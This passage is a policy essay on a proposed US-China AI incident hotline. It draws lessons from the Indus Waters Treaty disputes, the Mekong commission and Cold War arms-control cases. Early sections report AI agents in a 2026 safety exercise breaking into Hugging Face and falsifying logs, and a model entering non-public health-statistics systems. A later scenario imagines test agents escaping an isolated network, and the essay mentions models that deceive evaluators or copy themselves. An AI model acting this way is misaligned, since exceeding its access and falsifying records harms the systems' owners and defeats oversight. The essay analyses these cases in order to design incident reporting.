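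By 17 November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the line, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, Xi called for better communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This settled none of the three points, and neither government seems to have published answers since.

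Analysts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents that do real damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

Two incidents from 2026 show how much Triolo's trigger and Chan's threshold differ. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the victims had been Chinese, both incidents would have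 met Triolo's trigger. Chan's threshold would probably have excluded the Australian incident, and perhaps both.

A hotline's usefulness depends partly on who staffs it. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. If they staffed a hotline that way, an engineer would have to describe a software failure to a diplomat. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing safety institutions.

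Notifications and hotlines may also have to work fast. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to the specialists in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. Economic officials run the current dialogue, and they do not usually have staff on duty overnight for military emergencies.

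The researcher Christopher LaRoche is more concerned about what follows an alert. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An attacker would also claim it was an accident, so the receiving government needs a way to test that claim, such as logs or a promise to shut the agents down by a set time.

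The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, offer a partial model. The two centres exchange messages around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) suggests that their short standard forms would be useful for AI, because governments would have to settle technical and procedural questions before they could fill one in. For example, they would have to agree on a list of incident types before they could use a form with a box for "type of incident".

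### Why companies would have to report first

A government knows when it has moved or launched one of its own nuclear missiles, but private companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a government may not learn of an accident until the company reports it. Triolo therefore argues that each country first needs a system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two governments agree on which of those incidents to pass on.

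Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the nuclear model pointless for AI unless governments also regulate the companies. American rules encourage but do not require developers to give the government access to their models, and some of the recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed also fears that a channel between governments would draw attention away from the developer whose poor safety measures caused the accident.

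American developers have had some legal duties to report incidents, but these were not designed for a hotline. California passed a law in 2025 that gave developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the categories of incident in the law required that someone had been hurt or that a catastrophic risk had materialised. A developer might not have had to report an agent that broke into a foreign server and damaged nothing. Any report would have gone to a state emergency office, not to the federal government.

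Chinese law requires faster reporting of some incidents but also has gaps. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities. This rule mainly helps Beijing learn about attacks on Chinese networks. The duties specific to AI developers depend largely on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. China's safety framework names the risk of models escaping from test environments, but it is only guidance. A Chinese laboratory whose unreleased model escaped during a test might therefore have no AI-specific duty to report it.

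Washington is unlikely to impose much of a reporting duty on American companies for the sake of the channel. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If companies had to report to their own government and the reports then went to Beijing, opponents could easily call the requirement global governance, even though it would not be.

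### An invented incident over three days

Suppose both governments staff the channel day and night and have promised to report "serious" incidents involving their own models. On a Friday evening in San Francisco, a company is testing 200 AI agents on a network it believes is isolated, but somebody has left an internet connection open. Several agents find it and break into a maintenance server at a power company in eastern China.

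An alert reaches the on-call engineer within the first hour. The engineer has already seen a dozen false alarms that week and could close the alert without anyone else hearing of it, but looks at the traffic and stops the test.

By the third hour, the company's executives and lawyers know that the agents reached a Chinese address. If no law requires them to tell the US government, they may decide to wait until Monday, when they hope to know more.

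In the fifth hour the power company's staff notice the intrusion. They too could keep quiet, to avoid blame for weak security. If they report it, Chinese analysts may soon trace the traffic to American servers and suspect an attack. Beijing could then ask Washington about it through the channel, but asking would reveal what Chinese monitoring had picked up, so officials might prefer to watch and say nothing.

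The American company reports the incident to a federal agency in the tenth hour. The official on duty has to judge whether an incident that caused no blackout is serious, and could file the report without passing it on. Four hours later, the question of whether to notify Beijing reaches senior officials. Intelligence officers object that a message would reveal what an unreleased American model can do, and the officials could decide not to send one.

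They decide to send the message, and somebody has to draft it. The agents also entered a second Chinese server, at a different firm, which the Chinese do not appear to have noticed. A message that mentions only the first server would be accurate but incomplete.

The message arrives in Beijing in the nineteenth hour, on Sunday morning. The duty officer could leave it unanswered until the leadership decides what to say. The officer could also fail to pass it to the military unit preparing a response, as happened with the Norwegian rocket.

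On the second day, Beijing asks for the logs, and Washington sends an extract the company prepared. Even if the company is honest, the extract may be wrong, because agents that can falsify logs may have done so. Chinese engineers can compare the extract with the records on the power company's server, but they have no reason to look at the second server.

On the third day, China asks whether the agents reached anything else, and the United States must again decide whether to tell it. Whatever the United States answers, the channel gives China no right to check whether the company has changed how it runs its tests.

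Five American decisions stood between the first alert and a complete message: those of the engineer, the company, the agency, the senior officials and the drafters. If each would favour telling nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chance of a complete message is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

In practice, the decisions to report an incident are not independent, because an incident that is embarrassing or reveals a secret capability gives everyone in the chain a reason to keep quiet. The chance of notification would therefore be higher for minor accidents than for the incidents the other side most needs to hear about.

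### When a government has reason to tell

Suppose that disclosure would cost the sender *C* in embarrassment and lost secrets. If the sender stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the other side finds out anyway, and in that case the sender suffers a loss *B*, because its rival may think that it attacked or lied. A calculating government sends the message when

*C* < *qB*.

In the invented case *q* is fairly high, because the server is in China, and *B* could be enormous. American nuclear policy in 2022 suggested that the president might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear strategic attacks. Al-Sayed notes that these could include cyberattacks. Both governments want to contain an accident like this, and a hotline gives them a quick way to do it. The Soviet silence over Chernobyl shows that a government can still misjudge *q* or move too slowly.

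If an accident stays inside an American laboratory, Beijing has almost no chance of finding out and Washington has little reason to mention it. For example, a company might find that its new model can deceive its evaluators, or recover a model that had copied itself to another of the company's own machines. The channel could provide the first step of oversight only when the sender chose to use it. The receiver could check the message only against its own evidence and could not demand a correction.

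A real case from the spring of 2026 falls somewhere in between. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying materials for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, which draws on reporting by CNN. Had the troops boarded, the United States would have needed to explain itself to China within minutes. Once it had called them back, it could expect to gain little by reporting the mistake.

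## How disputes pass from a commission to experts and courts

If the United States asks China about an AI incident and gets no answer, it has nobody else to ask. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan has a fuller procedure. A disagreement that the two countries' commissioners cannot settle goes to an engineer or to a panel of arbitrators, whose decision binds both countries. India and Pakistan used this procedure for decades, through several wars. In April 2025, with two cases about the same dams still under way, India announced that it was putting the treaty in "abeyance".

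### Two commissioners and six rivers

The World Bank brokered the treaty, which gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan the three western ones, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab. The western rivers cross Indian-administered land before they reach Pakistan. India may build run-of-river power plants there, which generate electricity largely from a river's natural flow and store little water. Detailed annexes set how much water each plant may store and where its openings may be.

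Pakistan worries most about gates low in a dam. They let an operator nearly empty the reservoir and then hold back the river to refill it. But they also let the operator flush out the sediment that Himalayan rivers carry, which would otherwise fill the reservoir. Because the gates serve both purposes, an inspector cannot tell from them how India intends to use them.

The Permanent Indus Commission manages all this and has one commissioner from each country, normally a senior engineer. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* describes the commission's work as discussing how the treaty is carried out, touring the rivers and studying problems. The treaty requires the commission to meet at least once a year. Each country must also send the other its daily river and canal measurements every month, and either commissioner can ask to visit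 a particular site.

India must send Pakistan the design of a new plant at least six months before it starts building in the river, and Pakistan then has three months to object. In principle, the two sides therefore argue about the plant before construction starts, when it is cheaper to change.

### Questions, differences and disputes

The treaty has a separate word for a disagreement at each of three levels:

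- A **question** is any issue about what the treaty means, how it applies, or whether something has happened that might breach it. The commission examines it first.
- A **difference** arises if the commissioners cannot agree. Either of them can have it sent to a neutral expert if it falls into one of 23 mostly technical categories.
- A **dispute** is a difference that falls outside those categories, or one that the expert decides is unsuitable for an expert. The governments try to negotiate, and if that fails either can demand a court of arbitration.

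The neutral expert is one highly qualified engineer. A court normally has seven members. Each country appoints two, and the other three are a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer. If the countries cannot agree on those three, they draw lots to decide who will choose them.

A government cannot block a court by refusing to take part. According to the Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023), India did not appoint its two members or join the drawing of lots in the current case, so the World Bank's president was asked to name someone to draw the lots. The court has sat with five members. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, allows arbitration only if both sides agree to it.

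### Salal, Baglihar and Kishenganga

India and Pakistan settled their dispute over the Salal dam, on the Chenab, without going to an expert or a court. Pakistan objected to India's design in 1974, the commissioners could not agree, and the two governments reached a separate agreement in April 1978. India accepted shorter spillway gates and agreed to plug the low-level outlets permanently. Sediment then filled much of the reservoir within a few years. Indian engineers took this as a lesson about the harm such compromises can do, and they designed the next large dam on the river, Baglihar, with low gates.

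The commissioners discussed Baglihar for more than a decade. In January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank for a neutral expert, and the Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer. His determination of 12 February 2007 required India to lower the dam wall, store less water and raise the intakes that feed the turbines. But Pakistan lost on the point it cared about most, the low gates, which Lafitte accepted because he thought a modern dam on such a muddy river needed them. Both governments nevertheless accepted the decision.

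Pakistan took its dispute over India's Kishenganga hydroelectric plant to a court of arbitration in May 2010. The plant diverts water from one tributary of the Jhelum to another, which leaves less water for a Pakistani power station downstream. India appointed its arbitrators and argued its case. The court ruled in February 2013 that India could divert the water, and in December it required India to leave at least nine cubic metres a second in the river. It also ruled that India may not empty the reservoirs of future run-of-river plants to flush out sediment, except in an emergency.

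That last ruling took away much of what India had won at Baglihar, where an engineer had considered how to keep a dam working on a muddy river. The later panel, made up mostly of lawyers, considered how much control over the water Pakistan had agreed to give India in 1960. India then had good reason to prefer taking disputes to an expert, and Pakistan to prefer a court.

### Two cases about the same dams

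India planned another plant, Ratle, on the Chenab. Pakistan objected to its storage, intakes, gates and wall height, and also had unsettled objections to the design of Kishenganga. According to the Indian government, Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in 2015 and then withdrew the request. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan demanded a court of arbitration instead. On 4 October India asked the World Bank for a neutral expert to decide essentially the same design questions.

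India argued that the treaty lists dam design among the questions for an expert and bars a court from taking up a difference while an expert is dealing with it. Pakistan replied that it was asking what the treaty means for every plant India might build on the western rivers, which a ruling on two dams would not settle. Both arguments have some support in the text. An engineer can judge whether a gate is lower than it needs to be, but only after someone has decided what the treaty means by "needs".

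The World Bank's role is essentially procedural, so it had no authority to decide which government was right. In December 2016 it paused both appointments because it feared the two procedures would produce contradictory decisions. The pause lasted until October 2022, when the Bank let both procedures go ahead and appointed Michel Lino as neutral expert.

India has never appeared before the court, but it sent its objections to the World Bank. The court treated them as six arguments and unanimously rejected them all on 6 July 2023. It held that Pakistan had begun the case properly and that the later appointment of an expert did not end the court's power to hear the case. India said the court was illegally constituted and that the treaty did not allow parallel proceedings.

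In practice the two bodies divided the work sensibly. Lino decided in January 2025 that he could rule on the two designs, and noted that the court was considering questions at a "higher level" that would not fully answer his. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025), the court then explained that an expert's decision is final for the plant concerned, whereas a court's award also controls later experts and courts. The court was ruling on the authority of courts, and India gave its ruling no weight.

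The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague, provides the secretariat for both cases. The five arbitrators made the rulings, though news reports often attribute them to the organisation.

### What the court decided about dams

The award of 8 August 2025 starts from a general rule that India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan. The court reads the exceptions strictly, so India must follow the treaty even where good engineering practice would suggest a different design. India must try to design a plant without low outlets. If it cannot manage sediment any other way, it must choose the smallest outlet, placed as high as possible. India must also prove that its design complies.

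Storage was a harder question, and one of the five arbitrators dissented on it. The treaty allows "pondage", a small reserve of water that a plant builds up when electricity demand is low and uses when it is high. The court said that the pondage calculation should use the water that accumulates over seven days at a historically low flow, and that the maximum pondage is twice the amount the plant needs for its guaranteed output.

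What the plant needs depends on when its owner expects to run it. In a simplified case over one day, suppose a river brings 50 cubic metres a second. A plant that runs for 12 hours must store the other 12 hours' water:

50 × 12 × 3,600 = 2.16 million cubic metres.

If the designer installs larger turbines and plans to run them for only six hours a day, the plant must store 18 hours' flow, or 3.24 million cubic metres. The permitted storage has risen by half because of an assumption about operating hours, with no change in the river.

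Pakistan went back to the court about this, and the court addressed it in a further award on 15 May 2026. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) reports that India's assumptions about turbines and running hours must be realistic and match how the plant will operate, and that India may not choose them to inflate the storage. An agreement to limit compute would need similar rules, because somebody would also have to check a developer's assumptions about how it will use its chips.

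The court had to reach these conclusions without hearing from India. It questioned Pakistan closely and ordered it to produce old records of the Permanent Indus Commission, which had not settled the dispute but whose minutes recorded both countries' arguments. The arbitrators tried to reconstruct India's views from these records.

### India's suspension and the argument over it

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation. On 23 April India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism.

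The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces the further reasons India gave in its formal letter of 24 April: populations had changed since 1960, India needed more clean energy, and Pakistan had refused to renegotiate. Indian officials later added that Pakistan had used legal challenges to obstruct projects the treaty allowed. India had been asking to modify the treaty since January 2023, so the attack was not its only reason for wanting to be free of the old terms.

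Pakistan answered by letter on 8 May that "abeyance" is not a term in the law of treaties and that the treaty remained in force. It rejected the accusation of terrorism and said India could bring a case under the treaty's procedure if it believed Pakistan had breached the treaty. Pakistan promised to help set up another court quickly. It had received no reply by 11 June.

The Court of Arbitration first ruled, on 27 June 2025, that it could still hear the case. Under its terms, the treaty continues until both governments replace or end it by another treaty, and it does not mention suspension. International courts also judge their authority as of the day a case begins, and this one began more than eight years before India's announcement. Otherwise any government that expected to lose could end a case by renouncing the treaty. The arbitrators quoted a 1972 judgment in which the International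 Court of Justice applied the same principle to an aviation dispute between India and Pakistan.

On 31 August 2026 the court went further and ruled unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force. It considered the grounds that India had mentioned in public, according to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*. It found that the terrorism allegations, even if true, would not be a material breach of the treaty, which does not deal with terrorism or the use of force. It also found that changes in population, technology and climate did not meet the strict legal test.

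India's foreign ministry replied that the court had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions and that its rulings would not affect what India did on its projects (Latif, 2026). This position is hard to answer within the treaty. The court relies on a clause that lets it decide its own competence, but India says the court itself is unlawful, so the clause does not apply, and nobody can hear an appeal.

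India's objection is much weaker against the neutral expert, Lino, whom India itself requested. In December 2024, India assured him it understood that a final decision would be binding on it. Six months later, it told him that his hearings could not continue.

### Whether the expert continued

The case documents show that only India's participation in the expert process stopped after India's decision, although The Indian Express, reporting on the August 2026 rulings, said the process itself was "discontinued".

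India asked Lino in May and June 2025 to halt the proceedings. He refused on 17 June because agreeing would have let one party decide alone when a case stops and starts, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). He held a fourth meeting that November in Vienna, and only Pakistan attended. In late August 2026, the court's case page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, still listed the case as pending and included a letter to the parties dated 13 August and photographs of a fifth meeting.

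Lino has more evidence than the arbitrators. He toured Kishenganga and Ratle for nine days in June 2024 with both governments' cooperation, whereas the court visited only a Pakistani plant. India had also filed its main written argument in 2023. But it will probably never answer Pakistan's reply, so Lino arranged for engineers to run computer models he chose. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) lists calculations of how sediment would move through the Ratle reservoir, how water would flow near its gates, and how much sediment settled at Kishenganga. Pakistan may comment on the results and question the modellers, as may India if it returns.

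### A decision in a race with concrete

Pakistan feared that India would finish the disputed parts of Ratle before anybody ruled on them. Early in 2025 it asked Lino to seek a promise that India would not pour concrete up to the crest of the low spillway until 30 days after his next site visit. Lino refused on 11 April, saying that his powers covered the conduct of the case, not construction at the site. He warned that India might have to modify work it had already finished, and told it to send an updated schedule for its gates by 25 April. India announced the abeyance two days before that deadline and never sent the schedule.

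After that, Pakistan had to rely partly on press reports about a dam it once had the right to ask to visit. Lino found the reports vague and somewhat contradictory because they described both faster work and delays.

Pakistan also asked him to rule first on the gates and leave the storage for later. He declined in a letter of December 2025, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025). He reasoned that the parts of a dam depend on one another, so an early ruling might overlook something, and that saving a few months did not justify the risk. His timetable set the final decision for around 29 January 2027. On Pakistan's reading of India's last schedule, builders would finish concreting up to the crest of the low spillway on 31 January. The decision has since been delayed to July 2027.

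Unlike the expert, the court had the power to issue an interim order. Its order of 31 August 2026 bars India from pouring concrete for the dam wall and power intake above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, which probably means October 2027. India must also report changes to the building schedule. Pakistan had first asked for an order to stop work ten years earlier, in its original request.

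India accepted the expert but rejected the court, and only the court could order a pause. Checking whether India obeys should be fairly easy, since a rising dam wall is visible from space. Enforcing an order would be harder, because the court has no police and cannot impose a fine. Any consequence would have to come from Pakistan or other governments. In Downs and colleagues' terms, India faces a deep commitment and no penalty large enough to offset what it gains by building.

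### Data, floods and meetings

The commission last met in May 2022, so India and Pakistan had already missed the yearly meetings for 2023 and 2024 before the Pahalgam attack. With the suspension, India also stopped sending routine river data and receiving Pakistani inspectors.

Pakistan still has its own gauges. In May and early June 2025 they recorded two sudden changes in the Chenab's flow, with spikes in sediment. Pakistan told the court that India had almost certainly emptied and refilled the Baglihar reservoir. Pakistan's commissioner asked India's commissioner for an explanation on 27 May and had received no answer two weeks later. Pakistan could obtain information and compare it with what it knew of the dam, but it could not get an explanation, which is the third step of oversight. India did not give the court its own account.

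India still sent Pakistan some flood warnings, but not through the commission. In August 2025, during heavy monsoon rain, it alerted Pakistan to possible flooding through its diplomats in Islamabad and described this as a humanitarian gesture. Such warnings can save lives, but Pakistan cannot plan around them as it could if they were required, because India chooses when to send them. Russia's missile launch notices after it suspended New START were similar.

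### How long each route took

| Project and route | Began | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salal, agreement between governments | 1974 | April 1978 | About 4 years |
| Baglihar, neutral expert | January 2005 | 12 February 2007 | 2 years 1 month |
| Kishenganga diversion, court | May 2010 | 20 December 2013 | 3 years 7 months |
| Ratle and Kishenganga designs, court | 19 August 2016 | Competence, 6 July 2023 | 6 years 10 months |
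| | | General interpretation, 8 August 2025 | Almost 9 years |
| | | Storage, 15 May 2026 | Almost 9 years 9 months |
| | | Treaty status and interim order, 31 August 2026 | 10 years |
| Ratle and Kishenganga designs, neutral expert | 4 October 2016 | Expected July 2027 | About 10 years 9 months |

The World Bank's pause accounts for nearly six of those years. Excluding the pause, Lino will still have taken about four years and nine months from his appointment, compared with 21 months for Lafitte. India's absence and the time spent deciding whether Lino could hear the case explain part of the difference.

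Dams last for generations, so a late ruling can still be useful. It is harder to see how a late ruling would help with AI, because AI changes quickly. Pakistan filed its request ten months before researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An AI agreement that copied this procedure would need an expert named in advance, short deadlines, a rule for who decides whether a dispute goes to the expert or the court, and someone with the power to order a pause in the meantime.

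### Consultation without a decision on the Mekong

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam chose a milder arrangement for the Mekong. Their 1995 agreement created the Mekong River Commission, which has a permanent secretariat with technical staff. A country that wants to dam the main river must first submit the design for consultation. The others have six months to study it, or longer if they all agree. They try to reach a common position, but they have no veto. Neither the commission nor a court can settle a disagreement for them, so it goes back to the governments.

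Laos was the first to use the procedure for a dam on the main river, when it submitted the Xayaburi project in September 2010. A Thai company led the project, and Thailand would buy most of the electricity. The secretariat's review found serious gaps in the plans for letting fish and sediment past the dam. In April 2011 Laos said the consultation was complete. The other three countries wanted more time, and Vietnam, whose delta depends on the river's sediment, proposed putting off all dams on the main river for ten years.

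That December, ministers from the four countries agreed that the river needed further study, but they did not agree on whether Laos had to wait for it. Laos held a ceremony to start construction in November 2012, about two years after the consultation began, and the plant opened commercially in October 2019. Thailand's position was especially awkward, because its government had asked for more study while its state electricity company signed a contract to buy the power.

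The consultation led Laos and the developer to add better fish passages to the dam, along with low gates to let sediment through. The developer says these changes cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The downstream countries on the Mekong wanted the low gates, although Pakistan has opposed gates of this kind on the Chenab for decades.

Laos kept the project and could make these changes without admitting that its first design broke any rule. Vietnam did not get the delay it wanted, but Laos stayed in the commission, took later dams through the same procedure, and allowed joint monitoring of fish and sediment around Xayaburi after it opened. India has withdrawn from the neutral expert's case and never joined the court case. Pakistan has won several binding awards but has no inspectors at Ratle.

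## How contested matters are handled outside the formal channel

India abandoned its procedure, but most governments keep sending delegates to the commission and raise their worst disputes elsewhere, such as at press conferences, in letters between leaders or in negotiations about other subjects.

Governments have practical reasons for handling contested matters outside the formal channel. A government that lays out its evidence in a commission also shows its rival how it gathers intelligence. A private complaint avoids public embarrassment. Commission delegates can discuss only the agreement they serve, so they cannot offer a concession on another issue in return for a correction. India wanted roughly this kind of exchange when it tied the Indus waters to terrorism. Delegates whose government has told them to deny a breach will also keep denying it until someone more senior changes the policy.

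Washington and Moscow took two large disputes outside their commissions, one over a radar and one over a cruise missile. Only the radar dispute left its treaty in force.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Farther inland, a large radar could follow incoming missiles overhead and guide interceptors towards them, which would help build the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. In a paper attached to Powell's July 1988 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, White House staff explained that the rule mattered because such radars take years to build, so illegal construction would give the other side a long warning.

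In the early 1980s American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Podvig and Woolf think the Soviets picked the site mainly because it was convenient.

The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and published the accusation in a report the next year. Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also complained about new American radars at Thule, Greenland, and Fylingdales, England. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in this complaint, but Moscow never managed to use it to offset the American accusation.

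The Reagan administration had more than one reason to go public. Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not permit. Evidence that the Soviets were already breaking the treaty helped him answer the plan's critics.

Soviet officials knew the accusation was correct. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet arms control official Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that Moscow had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking, which they disputed. More technical discussion in the commission would not have helped much, since the Soviet side already understood the problem.

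In September 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The trip grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The party included a physicist and an engineer and spent almost four hours there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*. The legislators concluded that the radar's position and direction broke the treaty. They also largely agreed that it would be unsuitable for guiding interceptors, and they doubted that it would be much good for watching space, which Soviet delegates also had to concede in the commission.

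A State Department spokesman said such tours were no substitute for effective verification. He was right, but the visitors had no intelligence sources to protect, so they could tell anyone what they had seen. Earlier that year, the Senate had already voted 93 to 2 to call for dismantling the radar, and the House had voted 416 to 0 that it broke the treaty, according to the Reagan Library (1987).

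### What Moscow hoped to get for it

Two months after the visit, six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, set out what Moscow might ask for in return. Their memo, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), suggested stopping work on the radar for more than a year if the Americans did the same in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the ABM Treaty. That would have been a large gain for Moscow because it would have constrained Reagan's missile defence plans.

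The officials called all the other American accusations biased and false, which comes close to admitting this one. They suggested leaving the others to the commission rather than discussing them at the coming summit. The leaders would then bargain over the serious violation, and the commission would get the charges that Moscow had already decided to reject.

In Washington, Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a material breach, which would give the United States a legal right to suspend the treaty. Some thought this was the only honest course. Others warned that declaring one and then doing nothing would look weak, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. But both options the staff drew up had the United States announce that there would be no treaty cutting strategic arms until the Soviets resolved the violation.

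The Soviets first softened their position in private. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet official, had lunch alone with the American representative, William Burns, during a review of the treaty in Geneva in August 1988. Karpov said the Soviets recognised that the radar was in the wrong place and were prepared to remove everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Office's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze later offered to turn the site into an international space centre, or to dismantle the radar in return for a period in which neither side would leave the treaty. The Americans kept insisting on demolition.

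In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev promised in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. His account was at best incomplete, since his own name was on the memo of November 1987.

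The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the following May that demolition of the 30-storey building had finally begun. The treaty's rule was upheld, but the dispute had already done some damage. Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, counted unresolved compliance problems like this one among the reasons Reagan stopped observing the limits in the two SALT agreements in 1986.

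### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Each side could inspect the other's sites until 2001. After that, each had only its national technical means, such as satellites.

The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats told reporters in November 2018 that Russia had allegedly exploited this rule by flying the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal. Together they amounted to a breach only if both used the same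 missile, which is very hard to establish from a satellite image. An article in The Diplomat (2018) suggested that proving it would take advanced methods, such as intercepting the radio data that a missile sends back in flight.

The American government therefore had a strong case that it did not want to reveal. American analysts noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and published the accusation in July 2014, without naming the missile.

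The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had not met since 2003, took up the dispute only in November 2016, more than two years after the public accusation. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that a White House official named the missile in a speech at a Washington research institute on 29 November 2017. The commission met on the dispute for the second time two weeks later.

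Russia at first did not acknowledge that the missile existed. Once the Americans had named it, Russia acknowledged it but said its longest test flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. Podvig pointed out on his own website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), that this was no defence, because the treaty banned missiles *capable* of flying more than 500 kilometres, whether or not anyone had tested them that far. He still thought that the American evidence was not particularly strong and that the violation was too minor to justify ending the treaty.

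The two governments also disagreed about what Washington had shared. According to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, listed three things Russia needed: the name of the missile, the particular test launches, and objective data showing that it had flown too far. By then the Americans said they had supplied the name and the coordinates of the tests, but they never handed over the data. Coats thought Russia was asking for more information to learn how the Americans had caught it. He may well be right, but an innocent government would also have asked for the data, to clear itself.

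### Russia's complaints and its last offer

Russia had three complaints of its own, according to *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* by Topychkanov, Kile and Davis. The United States practised missile defence against target rockets that resembled banned missiles. Its armed drones arguably met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. It had also installed the Mk-41 launcher on land in eastern Europe to fire interceptors, and American warships use the same launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

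American officials called these complaints a distraction. But Russia had raised the first two as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent them to answer the charge about the 9M729. At least one independent American expert thought the launchers would break the treaty if the United States put cruise missiles in them.

The Moscow Times (2018) reported that in December 2018 Ryabkov ruled out letting Americans alone inspect the Russian missile and said any inspections should take place in both countries. The two sides met in Geneva the next month. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not exceed the permitted range, if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire banned missiles.

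The United States refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of arms control, said an inspection could not confirm the missile's range. A display in a hangar couldn't confirm it, and Russia could shorten a demonstration flight by leaving out some of the fuel. But former officials and experts from both countries had suggested inspecting the missile to work out its range, and because of the refusal, nobody found out how much an inspection could have shown.

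The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. The White House said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed. The commission had met twice in that time.

### Why one treaty survived

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First raised with Moscow | 1983 | 2013 |
| First discussed in the treaty's commission | 1983 | November 2016 |
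| Public accusation | 1984 | 2014 |
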